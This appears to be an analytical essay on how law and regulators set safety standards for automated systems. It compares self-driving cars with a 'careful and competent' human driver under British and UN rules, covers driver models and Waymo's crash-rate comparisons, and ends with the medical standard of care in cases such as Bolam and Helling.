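Courts have begun to hear the first major group of injury suits over foundation models. Ramakrishnan reports that the alleged harms include suicides that chatbots induced. Rhode Island's wording would be hard to apply to such a case, because a lawyer would have to identify the humans who "perform the same function" as a chatbot that someone talks to every night. Those humans could be friends, counselors or strangers on the internet, who owe very different levels of care.

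The American Law Institute's principles may eventually give judges more guidance, at least for bodily injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor, are writing them. In Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld said the aim was to find out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". The principles were still in draft when the institute's advisers met in June 2026.

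The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, removes the comparison with a human. Courts would apply the existing tests for a defective product and also consider whether people could understand and override the system, whether the developer maintained reasonable safety measures, and how thoroughly it tested the model before release. Following the state of the art would not be a complete defense, so an industry could not protect itself by improving slowly. Developers would have to keep safety records for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a company that failed to produce them, which would make it easier to get the evidence needed for a cost-benefit test. But the bill excludes models built and used only for a single, well-defined task in a constrained environment, so it would probably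 not cover the software in many driverless cars. Existing product law and the vehicle rules would still apply to their crashes.

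## The careful and competent driver in vehicle law

Unlike courts, which apply liability rules after a crash, vehicle regulators have to decide beforehand whether a machine may drive itself, often with little or no crash record. Lawmakers in Britain and at the United Nations have told them to compare the machine with a careful and competent human driver, although some machines may already be safer than that driver.

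Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must decide that a car can drive itself safely and legally before it may do so with nobody watching the road. The Act defines "safely" as to an "acceptably safe standard", which is vague, so it also requires the minister to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without self-driving vehicles. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement, and the minister cannot authorize any vehicle until it takes effect.

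British law already judges human drivers against the standard of a careful and competent driver, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) notes. A driver must be both, so a skilled driver who is texting falls short, as may a nervous beginner who is careful but not yet competent.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum also writes rules for countries outside Europe, adopted two parallel regulations in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The UN regulation is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and accept one another's approvals. The technical regulation is a common text that countries with other systems, such as the United States, can use for their own rules.

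The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper published shortly before the vote, quotes the UN regulation as requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The January draft of the technical regulation set the same level and also required the system to be free from unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, while the Department for Transport expected early 2027.

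The UN rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told a March meeting that they rely more on the maker's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case, according to session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Much of the assessment therefore depends on which human driver the maker chooses for comparison. In a proposal to amend UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain asked that makers explain how they determine and apply the human level, using either a reference driver model (equations that stand in for the driver) or a list of behaviors. Two makers could then meet the same requirement by comparing their cars with different drivers.

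### The Law Commissions' three options

The British wording grew out of a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. In their joint report of January 2022, they described three possible standards, from the safest to the least safe:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
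- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

"As safe as a careful and competent driver" is a stricter standard than "safer than the average driver", because the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy, distracted or disqualified, while careful and competent drivers cause very few accidents. Suppose that 90 of every 100 drivers are careful and cause one crash per million miles, that the other ten cause 21, and that everyone drives the same distance. The average is then three crashes per million miles. A machine that causes two would have a third fewer crashes than the average driver but twice as many as a careful one, so it would meet only the average-driver standard.

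The average also doesn't show what kind of mistake the machine makes. The Law Commissions pointed out that a low standard would allow occasional collisions as bad as those caused by drunk or disqualified drivers. When people drive like that, the public wants them punished, and between 2009 and 2018 courts in England and Wales imprisoned 1,357 people for causing death by dangerous driving. A regulator that used the average as its standard would have to count a similar death toward the permitted total, and there would be no driver to prosecute.

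The fault-accident standard appealed to a few respondents because accidents are easier to count than careful habits. It is less demanding than the careful-driver standard, since someone can tailgate for years without causing an accident if other people keep braking in time.

Of 89 respondents, 24 preferred the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver and five the driver without a fault accident. The other 38 offered variations or alternatives, some of which would have become stricter as technology improved. Thatcham Research, the insurers' research center, proposed a competent driver in a car with the most advanced driver assistance available. That standard is a person using a machine, so it rises as the assistance improves. Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested starting at 5 percent safer than human drivers and requiring another 5 percent every other year, which would compound to about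 43 percent fewer crashes after 20 years.

The Law Commissions saw some attraction in a rising standard, but thought the choice was a political one for ministers. They recommended that the law require a measurable standard, including a comparison with the harm that human drivers cause in Great Britain. Parliament set the standard at that of the careful and competent driver "or higher". PACTS (2024), a road safety advisory council, said this set "a high bar".

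### Equivalent or higher

On June 17, 2026, the Department for Transport proposed a safety standard for automated vehicles "equivalent" to that of careful and competent drivers. In its draft, the department describes this as a minimum. The minister responsible, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the vehicles should be "at least" as safe as those drivers.

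The department had asked for evidence the year before and received 80 responses, which it summarized in a companion paper, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). A number of respondents thought the careful and competent driver too low a standard for a machine that sees more than a person and never gets distracted. Some said the standard implied accepting the current number of road deaths. Others expected the public to reject self-driving cars unless they were much safer than people. In earlier responses to the Law Commissions, KPMG noted that software can repeat an error in a way no individual driver can, and the research project Driverless Futures? said that people expect more safety when they put their lives in someone else's hands.

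Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a standard higher than careful and competent, and that nobody could measure one. Other respondents warned of slower approvals, higher costs and fewer companies entering the market. One thought that overcautious machines might provoke human drivers to drive more aggressively. The department accepted most of this. It added that a higher standard might exceed the UN regulation's requirements, and that a delay would postpone the cars' safety benefits.

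The complaint about measurement loses some force because it also applies to the chosen standard. The department found no clear definition of careful and competent driving in the responses, and participants in its six public workshops often found the phrase ambiguous. Respondents did suggest higher standards that can be measured, such as being ten times safer than human drivers, or reacting faster than the 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable for a person. The advantage of "careful and competent" is that driving examiners and courts have long applied it.

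The argument about delay depends on how far the standard would exceed human driving ability. The Law Commissions cited research by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, to argue that even cars 5 to 10 percent safer than people would save lives at once and could improve later. A standard that kept such cars off the road for years would probably lead to more deaths. But the department also cites Waymo's American record as evidence that current self-driving cars can outperform the average driver. If the leading company could already meet a moderately higher standard, that standard would delay only its weaker competitors. Some of their cars might still be safer than the drivers they replaced, so the delay could still lead to avoidable deaths, but far fewer than if no company could comply.

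### Why the draft has no number

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or matching the safest few percent. Officials declined to set one. No company runs self-driving cars at scale in Great Britain, and small trials in a few places would not produce enough data for statistically significant results. Human crash rates vary by type of road, and some police forces have struggled to record collisions reliably. Crash statistics also come too late to help a minister decide whether to allow a new vehicle on the road.

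These are good reasons not to require a number before approval. The Law Commissions cite a RAND calculation that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to show with 95 percent confidence that it caused 20 percent fewer deaths than the average American driver. The Waymo research that the department cites covers 56.7 million miles. Comparing minor crashes takes less driving because they are far more common than deaths.

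The case against a numerical target is weaker after approval, when data start to accumulate. The Law Commissions expected the standard to be used mainly at that stage, so they wanted it to be measurable. The department could have set a target for later years and based the approval decision on other evidence, but its draft sets no outcomes beyond the Act's two general aims.

### Ten principles about behavior

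The draft describes instead how a good driver behaves. Participants in the workshops had found this the natural way to describe careful driving, and examiners can observe behavior before a car has any crash record. Under the ten principles, self-driving vehicles should

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
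4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

The draft comes closest to defining the reference human in its explanation of the tenth principle. Any comparison with human drivers, or use of their data, should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obedient to traffic rules, in comparable places and circumstances. The Law Commissions had suggested a similar pool of drivers, leaving out the harm caused by unlicensed, disqualified, drugged and drunk drivers.

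A comparison with human drivers depends on which country they drive in, as well as whether they are sober. The Law Commissions reported that some American states had more than four times Britain's rate of road deaths. A car that halved the rate in one of those states would still have more than twice the British rate if it performed equally well in both places.

The principles leave much to the assessor. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt the examiners' framework for self-driving cars, at first for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter standard for assessing automated lane-keeping systems. It would define the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners, which would probably exclude many people who drive carefully every day.

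The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The next day the transport technology association ITS UK published a summary of its submission, *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The association supported the draft but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements, close to what the Law Commissions had recommended four years earlier. The government had apparently not published its response by early December. Lightwood planned to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, and the department expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of that year.

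### When most vehicles exceed the minimum

A minimum standard still keeps out unsafe newcomers after most vehicles have passed it, but it does little to constrain the vehicles already above it. Suppose again that a careful driver causes one crash per million miles. One company's cars cause 0.2 and another's cause 0.9, so both pass. If a software update raises the first company's rate to 0.6, its cars still pass, although they now crash three times as often and cause 40 more crashes per 100 million miles.

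A regulator could penalize the company if its cars broke traffic law. The Law Commissions also wanted the regulator to have the power to order improvements after an incident. But they advised against withdrawing authorization for incidents within the accepted tolerance, unless evidence suggested enough repetition to breach the overall standard. The company would have more room to get worse the further its cars had outperformed people.

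The Act's second aim, better road safety overall, can require more than human equivalence. The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to improve road safety, but this depends on how people use them. In the earlier example, the average driver causes three crashes per million miles and the careful driver causes one. If self-driving cars as safe as the careful driver replace 100 million miles of average driving, crashes fall from 300 to 100. But suppose cheap robotaxis also attract 250 million miles of travel that people would otherwise have made by train or not at all. The cars then cause 350 crashes, and the roads are more dangerous than before. To meet the second aim, the cars would have to be safer than the careful driver, causing fewer than about 0.86 crashes per million miles.

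The second aim also becomes more demanding as conventional driving gets safer, but not as the best machines improve. The government wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on British roads by 65 percent by 2035. If the average crash rate fell in the same proportion, from 3 to 1.05 per million miles, replacing average drivers with machines that caused one crash per million miles would barely reduce crashes. The aim would also become harder to apply if most traffic were automated, because few human drivers would remain for comparison.

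The minister has to assess the performance of self-driving vehicles and publish a report each year, which could supply the evidence for a higher standard. The minister may revise the safety principles without a new Act, and a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it, so raising the standard would be easier than setting it was. The higher standard would presumably also apply to cars already on the road, since the company responsible for them has to make sure that they still pass the self-driving test. But the minister would have no duty to raise the standard even if a report showed that every fleet was five times safer than a careful driver. Several respondents asked for regular reassessment, but the draft contains no schedule for it.

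The UN rules may offer another way to raise the standard, because they also require makers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. A risk that was reasonable when nobody could prevent it may become unreasonable once a cheap fix exists, much as under the Hand formula. It is unclear whether approval authorities will read "unreasonable risk" that way, and some respondents to the Department for Transport thought the phrase too vague to apply.

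### Machines that do not drive like people

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2021) reports that some people questioned whether regulators could compare machines with humans, because machines would make different kinds of mistakes. Respondents in 2025 said that self-driving cars shouldn't have to imitate human driving, and some wanted regulators to judge the cars by outcomes.

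Requiring a machine to imitate a careful human driver could rule out driving that is safe for the machine. A careful person slows down at night because headlights reach only so far. A car with sensors that work in the dark might safely go faster, within the speed limit, and an examiner who expected it to slow down would wrongly mark it down. Most of the draft principles avoid this problem because they describe a result. The principle on road and weather conditions, for example, calls for "safe margins" without specifying their size. However, the examiners' detailed criteria could still require the car to drive like a human.

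Some human driving habits are worth requiring even of a machine that doesn't need them, because pedestrians and other drivers learned to predict what a car will do by watching people drive. A car that always stopped in time, but braked so late that a pedestrian jumped out of the way, would be bad to share a street with. The principle of predictable behavior covers this problem, which crash figures might not show.

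A test of behavior can also catch failures that come before an emergency. In the Santa Monica case, Koopman objected that a careful driver would have adjusted to the school drop-off or taken another route. The principle on hazards covers the adjustment, so a car that didn't adjust could fail it no matter how quickly it braked afterward. None of the ten principles mentions route choice, although some respondents listed careful route planning among the habits of a good driver.

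A more serious problem is that an examiner can infer less from a machine's good driving than from a person's. A person who handles roundabouts, cyclists and rain well during a driving test will probably cope with a situation the test left out, because people have general common sense. A machine may handle all of those and still misread something any learner would understand, such as the extended arms of a stopped school bus. Respondents to the department's call for evidence warned that self-driving cars might vary less than people do and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. Every car with the same software could then make the same mistake. Simulations and track tests can reveal such errors before approval, but only in the situations somebody thought to include. Other errors will have to be found by monitoring cars in use, and the department has not yet decided what to measure.

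## Driver models and crash comparisons

Engineers quantify human driving in two ways. A reference driver model simulates how a careful and competent driver would react during a few seconds of a single emergency. Researchers also calculate crash rates from records of real crashes and miles driven. These rates cover millions of miles but describe drivers in general, including careless ones.

### The model driver in UN Regulation No. 157

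UNECE's Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on highways at up to 130 km/h. It is older than the rules adopted in 2026 and much more specific about the human. An annex divides emergencies into preventable and unpreventable ones, depending on whether a simulated careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. One such emergency is a cut-in, in which a slower car suddenly moves into the lane ahead. The model driver responds to it in four steps:

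1. The other car drifts more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane. The driver ignores anything less as normal wandering.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.59 m/s², about three quarters of the acceleration of gravity. The rate of build-up, called jerk, is 12.65 m/s³.

The driver never steers and brakes only if the time to collision (the time until the cars would touch if neither changed speed) is under two seconds.

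Japanese experts developed this model. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's parameters came from emergency stops performed by trained drivers. The annex adds that the figures take account of attentive drivers in cars with driver assistance, so the reference human is already partly assisted by a machine.

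### A cut-in at 17 meters

Suppose a car is traveling at 100 km/h when another cuts in front of it at 60 km/h. The gap closes at 40 km/h, or 11.11 m/s. To avoid a crash, the car behind has to slow by 40 km/h before it reaches the other car. The table compares the model driver with a machine that has the same brakes but a delay of only 0.2 seconds.

| Stage | Model driver | Machine |
|---|---|---|
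| Delay before braking | 11.11 × 0.75 = 8.33 m | 11.11 × 0.2 = 2.22 m |
| Braking builds up | 11.11 × 0.6 − 12.65 × 0.6³ ÷ 6 = 6.21 m | 6.21 m |
| Full braking from the remaining 8.83 m/s | 8.83² ÷ (2 × 7.59) = 5.14 m | 5.14 m |
| Gap needed | 19.68 m | 13.57 m |

If the gap is 17 meters, the model driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 23 km/h, while the automated system avoids it with more than three meters to spare. The crash still counts as unpreventable because the test is whether the model driver could have avoided it. The annex notes that automated systems may be able to prevent some of these crashes, and the regulation requires them to keep trying but does not require them to succeed.

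The calculation leaves out the 0.4 seconds for judging the risk. Including that time adds 4.4 meters, so the model driver needs 24.1 meters from the moment the other car drifts too far. A machine would also need some time to recognize the cut-in. These distances are for a dry road, with the other car holding its speed and nobody following close behind.

A separate clause on cut-ins doesn't use the model driver. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

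closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

At 11.11 m/s this comes to 1.28 seconds, or 14.2 meters. The clause is less strict than a comparison with the model driver's 19.7 meters suggests, because it measures the gap later, when the other car's front tire is 0.3 meters past the lane marking. It also applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

Suppose the other car is 1.8 meters wide and drifts at 1 m/s from the middle of a 3.5-meter lane. When its tire reaches the clause's starting point, the model driver would need a gap of about 15.5 meters to avoid a crash, so the clause is stricter by little more than a meter. By then the 17-meter gap has shrunk to 12.8 meters, so the clause doesn't require the system to avoid that crash either.

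Regulation No. 157 defines "unreasonable risk" as more risk than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle poses, so a rule against such risk still holds the machine to a human standard and does not require it to use its faster reactions. A 2026 amendment proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would restate the duty to avoid "preventable" collisions, which could likewise mean collisions that a competent human driver could prevent.

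### Two careful drivers in one regulation

The annex also contains an alternative, the Fuzzy Safety Model, and makers can take guidance from either model. The fuzzy model represents a driver who anticipates trouble and slows down gently. In the same cut-in at 100 and 60 km/h, it prescribes some braking when the gap is below about 100 meters, and firm braking of 4 m/s² below about 67 meters. In the Japanese model, the driver perceives no danger until the gap is 22 meters.

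*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes. The cases came from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving. In each case, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event without the volunteer's braking, kept the car at a constant speed, and let each model take over.

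The Japanese model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The fuzzy model generally braked much earlier, possibly because it overreacts to small sideways movements. The researchers concluded that neither model represents a careful and competent driver well.

The comparison slightly favors the volunteers, because a near-crash is by definition a crash that somebody avoided. This bias explains little of the result, since only three of the researchers' initial 685 events were crashes. The researchers excluded distracted drivers but did not select the others for skill. A machine could therefore outperform the Japanese model and still handle a cut-in worse than an ordinary, attentive driver.

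The outcome also depends on how the simulation describes the other car. Regulation No. 157 assumes that the other car holds a constant speed as it cuts in. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) compared real maneuvers on German motorways with simplified versions of them and found that the simplification significantly changed the results. Changing the driver model or the description of the traffic can reclassify a preventable crash as unpreventable, even when the automated car stays the same.

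### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo calls its own model driver NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". The company's 14 mph estimate for the Santa Monica crash is based on this model. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, all at Waymo, explains how the company compares its software with NIEON before putting cars on the road without a driver.

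The Japanese model always takes the same time to react. NIEON's response time varies, because people respond sooner to a car that swerves at them than to one that slowly drifts. Engström and colleagues, also at Waymo, fitted it to human responses in real traffic conflicts. In simplified form, the relationship is a straight line:

response time = a + b × time the danger takes to become clear

The slope, b, describes how much ambiguity slows people down. The intercept, a, is the response time when the danger is obvious at once. Lowering the intercept by 0.3 seconds makes the driver respond 0.3 seconds sooner in every conflict and shortens the gap needed in the cut-in above by 3.3 meters. A regulator could use this to set a stricter human standard without rewriting the rest of the model. But people can only respond so quickly, and an intercept of, say, 0.1 seconds would describe a machine rather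 than a human driver.

NIEON already has one advantage over a human driver, who has to choose a maneuver without knowing how it will end. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever has the best outcome.

Waymo's software has to roughly match or beat NIEON across groups of similar scenarios, such as conflicts with cyclists, but not in every individual scenario. Kusano and colleagues defend NIEON as a demanding benchmark by citing tests on reconstructed fatal crashes, in which it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent when responding to someone else's mistake. Waymo reported in 2022 that its own software had reduced that risk by 93 percent in those reconstructions.

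The software left less than half as much risk as the model driver, so the difference is larger than it looks. But because NIEON is a minimum standard, a system that removed only 85 percent of the risk would also pass.

The tests also cover only emergencies that another road user starts. They can show that a car braked well for a child who ran out, but not whether it should have been going slower near a school, which was Koopman's objection. They don't predict a crash rate either, because they don't weight the scenarios by how often they occur.

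### Calculating a human crash rate

To compare its cars with real drivers, Waymo divides the crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its robotaxis use, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a company could look more than three times safer by driving in Phoenix and comparing itself with drivers in San Francisco.

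Crash rates for human drivers and automated cars also have to use the same unit. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, which involved 3.3 vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the 3.3 figure.

Under-reporting is harder to correct. Waymo must report even minor contact to NHTSA, while people often don't report crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate to account for a national estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. With this correction, Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The true share of unreported crashes may differ between cities, but even with no correction the figure would be about 74 percent. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rate for serious injuries, so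 that comparison may understate how much lower its rate is.

The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo also can't compare crash rates at the same time of day, even though crashes are more frequent per mile late at night. None of its five cities has much snow, and analysts note that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). The results therefore apply to streets like the ones Waymo has chosen, and provide little evidence about rural roads in winter.

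### Results through June 2026

The newest police-record comparison, which Waymo announced on September 24, 2026, covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The latest insurance comparison is older and covers 25.3 million miles. Waymo carried it out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, according to the literature review in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

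The intervals in this table are calculated from the number of crashes or claims using the exact Poisson interval, a standard method for rare events. The calculation assumes that the human rate is known exactly.

| Outcome | Waymo's cars | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Crashes with any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
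| Property damage claims | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78–95% |
| Bodily injury claims | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72–99% |

Britain's Department for Transport cites an 85 percent cut in serious-injury crashes, which comes from an earlier study of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo. By December 2025, after 170.7 million miles, Waymo put the reduction at 92 percent. Both figures are based on three crashes, so the company added about 100 million miles without another serious-injury crash, when average human drivers would have had about 20. The count could still rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the report.

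Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 percent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent and now make up almost half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. The data don't include fault, so they don't show how many of the rear-end crashes the software could have prevented.

Liability claims come closer to measuring fault, since insurers generally pay them when their customer was responsible. Waymo (2024) says the human baseline came from over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. Waymo had very few claims by comparison, and both of its bodily injury claims were still open, according to its announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles*.

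Swiss Re and Waymo also used a second baseline, people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance. Against it, the reductions were 86 percent for property damage claims and 90 percent for bodily injury claims, each two points smaller than against the first baseline. This second baseline is close to the standard Thatcham Research suggested for Britain, a competent driver with the best assistance available, but it also includes careless drivers of new cars. On these figures, drivers of newer cars have about a seventh fewer property damage claims and a fifth fewer bodily injury claims than average, so adopting this benchmark would raise the standard only modestly.

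Waymo produced or helped produce all of these results, which is a reason for some caution. But its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and it publishes its mileage and identifies each crash by its federal report number. Outside researchers can therefore repeat the police-record analysis, and they would probably notice an error large enough to erase an 82 percent reduction.

### Deaths

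Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. At Abbott's figure of one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause an average of 2.7 deaths over 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than people would have about a 7 percent chance of causing none over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

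An imperfect fleet would need to drive billions of miles to be compared with human drivers, as in the RAND calculation. Wang and colleagues cite a similar German estimate of 6.62 billion test kilometers for a car about twice as good as human drivers. Excluding careless drivers from the comparison would increase the distance, because the remaining drivers cause fewer deaths to count.

While deaths are too rare to compare, serious injuries are a reasonable but imperfect substitute. A machine could avoid most injuries and still have an unusual fault that kills people when it occurs. Waymo's category combines serious injuries and deaths, so a small number of deaths could go unnoticed within an excellent overall figure.

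### When the machine is far ahead

British law uses the careful and competent driver as its standard, but crash rates describe the average driver. The same person may be attentive for one mile and look at a phone during the next. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for NIEON, its model of a sober and fully attentive driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

Knowing the careful driver's crash rate matters less when Waymo's lead over the average driver is large enough. Waymo's injury crash rate is 18 percent of the human average, so careful drivers would need a rate below that to beat it. If they crash a third as often as the average driver, as in the earlier example of British drivers, Waymo's rate is still 47 percent below theirs. Even without knowing careful drivers' actual rate, a regulator could judge whether they are plausibly safe enough to beat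 Waymo.

A system only 20 percent safer than the average driver would pass or fail depending on which human it was compared with. The human benchmark also remains useful for rejecting weak systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate, and showed only six of the 14 driving skills the researchers looked for.

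### Earlier and rival machines as benchmarks

A machine far ahead of people can get worse and still pass a comparison with human drivers. Waymo's published results could fail to show such a decline because they combine all its software releases. Suppose a new release has twice the injury crash rate of the earlier ones and drives 10 million miles. It would have about 13 injury crashes instead of seven, but the reduction for the whole fleet would still round to 82 percent. The increase would be noticeable in a comparison with the earlier releases, because at their crash rate, chance would produce 13 or more crashes only about one time in fifty.

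A company can make this comparison before release by running the old and new software through the same simulated emergencies. Both versions face identical traffic, so the company doesn't need to match roads or correct for unreported crashes. But each company is compared only with its own record, so a poor system could improve with every release and still be worse than a person. A rule against any decline would also be strictest for the company that had already improved most.

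Using a rival's machine as the benchmark avoids that problem, and researchers have already made such comparisons. Chen and Shladover compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, driverless Waymo cars, driverless cars from Waymo's former competitor Cruise, and automated cars with a human supervisor. Studying a single city removed some of the differences between roads, but the companies could still have driven in different neighborhoods and at different hours.

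Such comparisons also take longer as machines get safer. If one fleet had Waymo's serious-injury rate and another had twice that rate, each would have to drive about 2 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of showing a statistically significant difference. For a twofold difference in injuries of any severity, about 34 million miles each would be enough. A regulator comparing companies would do better to start with the more common injuries and examine each serious crash individually.

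Researchers who lack mileage data can compare the types of crashes instead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) makes this comparison for every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. At Waymo, intersection crashes account for about 8 percent of injury crashes, compared with about 40 percent for human drivers. Such comparisons can show what a system is bad at, but two companies could have the same mix of crashes even if one crashed ten times as often.

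The driver model in Regulation No. 157 could also represent a machine instead of a human without new mathematics. Replacing the 0.75-second delay with 0.2 seconds would make the 17-meter crash preventable. Regulators would first have to check how often a system that reacts so quickly brakes for cars that were never going to cut in. Needless hard braking can cause rear-end crashes, and the current calculation counts only the crashes that faster braking prevents.

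## The professional standard of care in medicine

A vehicle regulator can specify how quickly a careful driver brakes, but nobody has written comparable equations for a competent doctor, so courts ask other doctors what the defendant should have done. The competent doctor in this test works without AI as long as most doctors do. If most doctors come to rely on AI, the competent doctor will be one who uses it, without any change to the legal test. How quickly that happens depends on how much freedom courts give the profession to set its own standard.

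### Bolam and Bolitho

In the 1957 English case *Bolam*, a hospital gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraints to control the convulsions, and the patient was severely injured. Acceptable practice varied at the time, and Berz explains that the hospital was not negligent because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted its method. Several practices can pass this test at once, so a patient doesn't win just by finding experts who would have done something else.

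Forty years later, in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added a check. Two-year-old Patrick Bolitho had suffered catastrophic brain damage in a London hospital after his breathing failed and his heart stopped, and the dispute was over whether a doctor should have put a tube into his windpipe. Lord Browne-Wilkinson's judgment, quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, allows a court to find a doctor liable despite supporting professional opinion if the judge is not satisfied that the opinion is reasonable or responsible. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. The experts in this case had done so, and the defense won.

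Under *Bolam*, a responsible minority of doctors could start using an AI system without being negligent, and the majority could carry on without it. *Bolitho* might eventually force the majority to change. In *Marriott* (1999), which Berz cites, the court found it logically indefensible not to refer a patient for available diagnostic tests, even though the chance of serious harm was small. A court could reason the same way if a whole hospital ignored a proven AI system.

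### Custom in American courts

American courts traditionally protected doctors who followed their profession's custom. Peters (2024) reports in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that, for most of the twentieth century, legal scholars agreed such doctors were not negligent. Other trades never had this privilege, and custom did not protect the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. Courts justified the privilege mainly on the grounds that jurors can't judge medical methods and that doctors put their patients ahead of their profits. In 2017, the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed a decision under which customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

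Peters, who advised the drafters of a newer standard, thinks the custom rule protects outdated medicine and threatens doctors who improve on it. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict glucose control prevented complications of diabetes, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of annual tests, so a doctor who skipped tests was following common practice. University physicians often told Peters that it was legally safer to "stay in the pack" with a discredited treatment than to abandon it.

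Custom is also hard to prove. Expert witnesses often don't know what fraction of doctors would have done what the defendant did, so many courts instead let them say whether the care was acceptable. By 2000, twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected deference to custom and nine more had adopted the standard of a reasonable physician. Peters reports that most states now instruct jurors in similar terms, although the wording in many states is too confused for an exact count.

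### A cheap test for glaucoma

The Supreme Court of Washington went further than any of them in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), holding ophthalmologists negligent even though it accepted that they had followed their profession's practice. Their patient, Barbara Helling, had glaucoma, a disease in which pressure in the eye gradually destroys the optic nerve. By the time they found it, she was 32 and had lost most of her sight. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 because only about one in 25,000 people of that age had the disease. Justice Hunter wrote for the court that the pressure test was simple, inexpensive and harmless, and that it involved no judgment.

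Under the Hand formula, the result is less strange than it may look. If we value the loss of a patient's sight at $1 million, an invented figure, the expected loss per untested patient is $1,000,000 ÷ 25,000 = $40. A test would be worth giving if it cost less than $40, including the follow-up of any false alarms.

Justice Utter, concurring in *Helling v. Carey*, agreed with the result but was uneasy about morally blaming doctors who had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. The same objection applies to calling a driver careless for reacting more slowly than a computer.

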